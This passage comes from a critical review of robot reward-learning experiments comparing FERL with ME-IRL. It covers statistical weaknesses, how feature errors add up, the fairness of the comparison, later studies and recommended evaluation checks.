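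The evidence on planned paths is weaker than in the online experiment. Across all three tasks, the reward ratios did not differ significantly. The researchers suspected that the height task was responsible, so they repeated the analysis without it and found a difference in FERL's favour (F(1, 397) = 5.75). The paper reports a p-value of 0.0097, but this F-value corresponds to about 0.017, so the result is significant at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level. The choice of method accounts for only 1.4 per cent of the remaining variation. The researchers had a good reason to leave out the height task, since they had expected ME-IRL to cope with it, but they ran the second analysis only after the first had found no significant difference.

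When the researchers used expert demonstrations to combine the participants' features, FERL's advantage disappeared, and its reward error did not differ significantly from ME-IRL's.

### How errors in several features add up

The same participants' features had beaten ME-IRL when only one was missing. To see what changes when the robot needs several of them, let eᵢ be the error of learned feature i in a given state. If the weights are correct, the error of the reward is θ₁e₁ + θ₂e₂ + …, and its mean square is

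E[(Σ θᵢeᵢ)²] = Σ θᵢ² E[eᵢ²] + 2 Σ_{i<j} θᵢθⱼ E[eᵢeⱼ]

If the errors are unrelated and average to zero, the second sum is zero and the squared errors add up. If errors in different features tend to have the same sign, the second sum is positive (for positive weights) and the total grows faster. For three features with weights of 1 and a mean squared error of 0.04 each, the total is 0.12 with unrelated errors and 0.36 with identical ones.

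More features also widen the range of the reward, and rescaling divides by that range. If the range grows from 1 to 3, the squared errors shrink by a factor of nine, to 0.013 and 0.04. In the online experiment, one of the two features that affected the reward was an exact formula. The range was about 2 and only one feature contributed an error, so the same feature error of 0.04 gives a reward error of 0.01. The exact feature therefore made up for much of the clumsy teaching. The offline experiment had no exact feature, so the reward could only do comparably well if the errors in different features partly cancelled.

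The errors may not have cancelled out much, because each participant taught all three features with the same mouse and the same difficulty in judging depth. Someone who stops every trace too early will make both the laptop feature and the person feature too narrow. This is only a possible explanation, since the papers don't analyse the errors in this way.

Wrong features also lead to wrong weights. If a feature is too narrow, its totals are wrong, and the offline version may adjust several weights to compensate, while an online push changes only one weight.

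Small errors can combine to change the robot's choice of path. Suppose path A has a true cost of 7.0 and path B has a true cost of 6.5. If either the learned height feature or the laptop feature alone adds an error of 0.3 to B's estimated cost, the robot still chooses B. If both errors occur, B's estimated cost is 7.1 and the robot chooses A.

### Is the comparison fair?

The experiments favoured FERL because every true reward was a weighted sum of the features the person was teaching, which is the form FERL assumes. ME-IRL had to learn this form as well as the features. The results therefore show how much the right structure helps when a person's preferences have that structure. Someone might instead care about the cup's height only when the cup is above the laptop, which no weighted sum of height and closeness can express. They could try to teach the combination as a separate feature, but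 the experiments didn't test this.

The expert knew how FERL would use the traces and which feature formula to aim for. This could have biased the comparison in FERL's favor. The researchers respond that they took similar care over the demonstrations and gave ME-IRL more data and any known features. The results with participants' features also address this concern, but only for one missing feature.

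Counting data in states may also understate the effort of teaching with FERL. Neither version of the paper reports how many minutes the teaching took. At the largest amounts of offline data, FERL needed slightly more recordings than ME-IRL (33 versus 30 for three features). For each recording, the person has to move the arm to a new starting position and decide what to show. A demonstration takes longer to record, but a trace may take more thought, and the online version of FERL also requires the person to push the arm.

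The comparison of paths has a statistical weakness too. The researchers describe training each method on one set of ten traces or demonstrations per task, then planning 100 paths with the learned reward. The p-value therefore accounts for variation among the paths but not for variation in the training data. Since ME-IRL's reward error depended strongly on its demonstrations, another set could have produced a noticeably larger or smaller difference in behaviour.

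The researchers chose a deep ME-IRL network, based on methods published in 2016, as the baseline because they considered it the state of the art and because it needs no hand-made features. It consistently did better than a version that learns weights for 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 random features. This rules out one simpler baseline but doesn't show how FERL would compare with a stronger one. The researchers didn't tune either FERL or the ME-IRL network extensively.

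FERL and ME-IRL also differ in both the type of data and the model that learns from it. Testing a network that learned the whole reward from both traces and demonstrations would have helped separate the effects of the data and the model. A comparison with the robot's old reward, without the missing feature, would also have been useful, since a person who has recorded traces will want to know whether the robot has improved at all.

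The researchers attribute the offline result with participants' features to a difference in data: ME-IRL had only expert data from the real arm, while FERL had to use traces that novices made in a simulator. They recommend taking the result "with a grain of salt" and expect FERL to have a clearer advantage if people can guide a real arm. That is plausible, as participants complained about the mouse. The same handicap makes FERL's win in the online experiment more convincing. It is also a reason to repeat the offline experiment with a real arm, though it doesn't show how the repeat would turn out. The researchers accept that wrong or very noisy features can make the reward worse. They also accept that more demonstrations might cure ME-IRL's sensitivity to its data, but object that this would burden the person further.

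### Later comparisons

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison between FERL and a newer IRL method that learns from demonstrations alone. Ngui and colleagues used FERL as a baseline in 2026, but only to compare ways of learning a feature.

*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) contains the closest later test. Its method also learns a reward with neural networks and needs no predefined features. It slightly distorts each demonstrated trajectory, then trains the networks to rate the original above the distorted copies. It treats corrections similarly and also uses the person's rankings of the robot's own motions. In an experiment with simulated people, this method did better than FERL when features were missing, although FERL received ten feature demonstrations for each missing feature.

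A separate experiment in the same paper compared the new method with adversarial IRL, a method from 2018, but not with FERL. Fifteen simulated people taught a seven-jointed arm to carry coffee either close to the table or around a laptop. The new method received two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, while adversarial IRL received six demonstrations. The new method had significantly lower regret than adversarial IRL (p < 0.05) and did about as well as a method that was given all the relevant features from the start.

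This weakens the case that a robot has to learn features separately to learn from little data. Part of ME-IRL's difficulty may be that it has too few bad trajectories to compare with the good ones, and distorted copies supply these without extra work for the person. The result doesn't settle how FERL compares with modern learning from demonstrations, because the new method also uses corrections and rankings. Simulated people also have an exactly defined reward, so the result may not carry over to someone who is still working out how far the robot should stay from her laptop.

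### What to measure in another system

The following checks are recommendations that address the gaps in these experiments. No published study has tested them as a set.

1. Choose the test tasks before teaching the feature. In at least half of them, the shortest path should cross the area where the feature is high, and the laptop should sometimes be in a new place. Otherwise, easy tasks will hide the failures.
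2. Plan every task with the old reward, the new reward and a reward learned from demonstrations alone. Calculate the regret for each task and compare the rewards on the same tasks, so that differences in difficulty don't blur the result. Report the worst cases as well as the average, because a single spill over the laptop matters more than many slightly long detours.
3. If there is no formula for the true reward, which is the normal situation in a home, let the person judge. She can choose between pairs of motions without knowing which reward produced them, or use the robot for a while and count how often she still has to push it.
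4. If planning is slow, use recorded trajectories. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) selects the test trajectories with the highest learned reward, averages their true reward, and divides by the range of true rewards in the whole test set. The person's own scores could stand in for the true reward. Like the likelihood, this measure can't reveal a bad path that isn't in the set.
5. When a true formula is available, calculate the reward error with the scale and offset that fit best over all the states, instead of matching the lowest and highest values. Report it separately for states near the object and far from it.
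6. In simulation, replace the learned features with their true formulas one at a time. If the regret drops when the laptop feature becomes exact, that feature needs better traces. If the regret stays high even with all the formulas in place, the weights are wrong or another feature is missing.
7. Repeat the whole process with several people, who should record new traces and also give the pushes or demonstrations that set the weights. Measure the time from the first push to the new plan, including discarded recordings. Half as many states may still take longer to record if the person spends most of the session deciding where to start.
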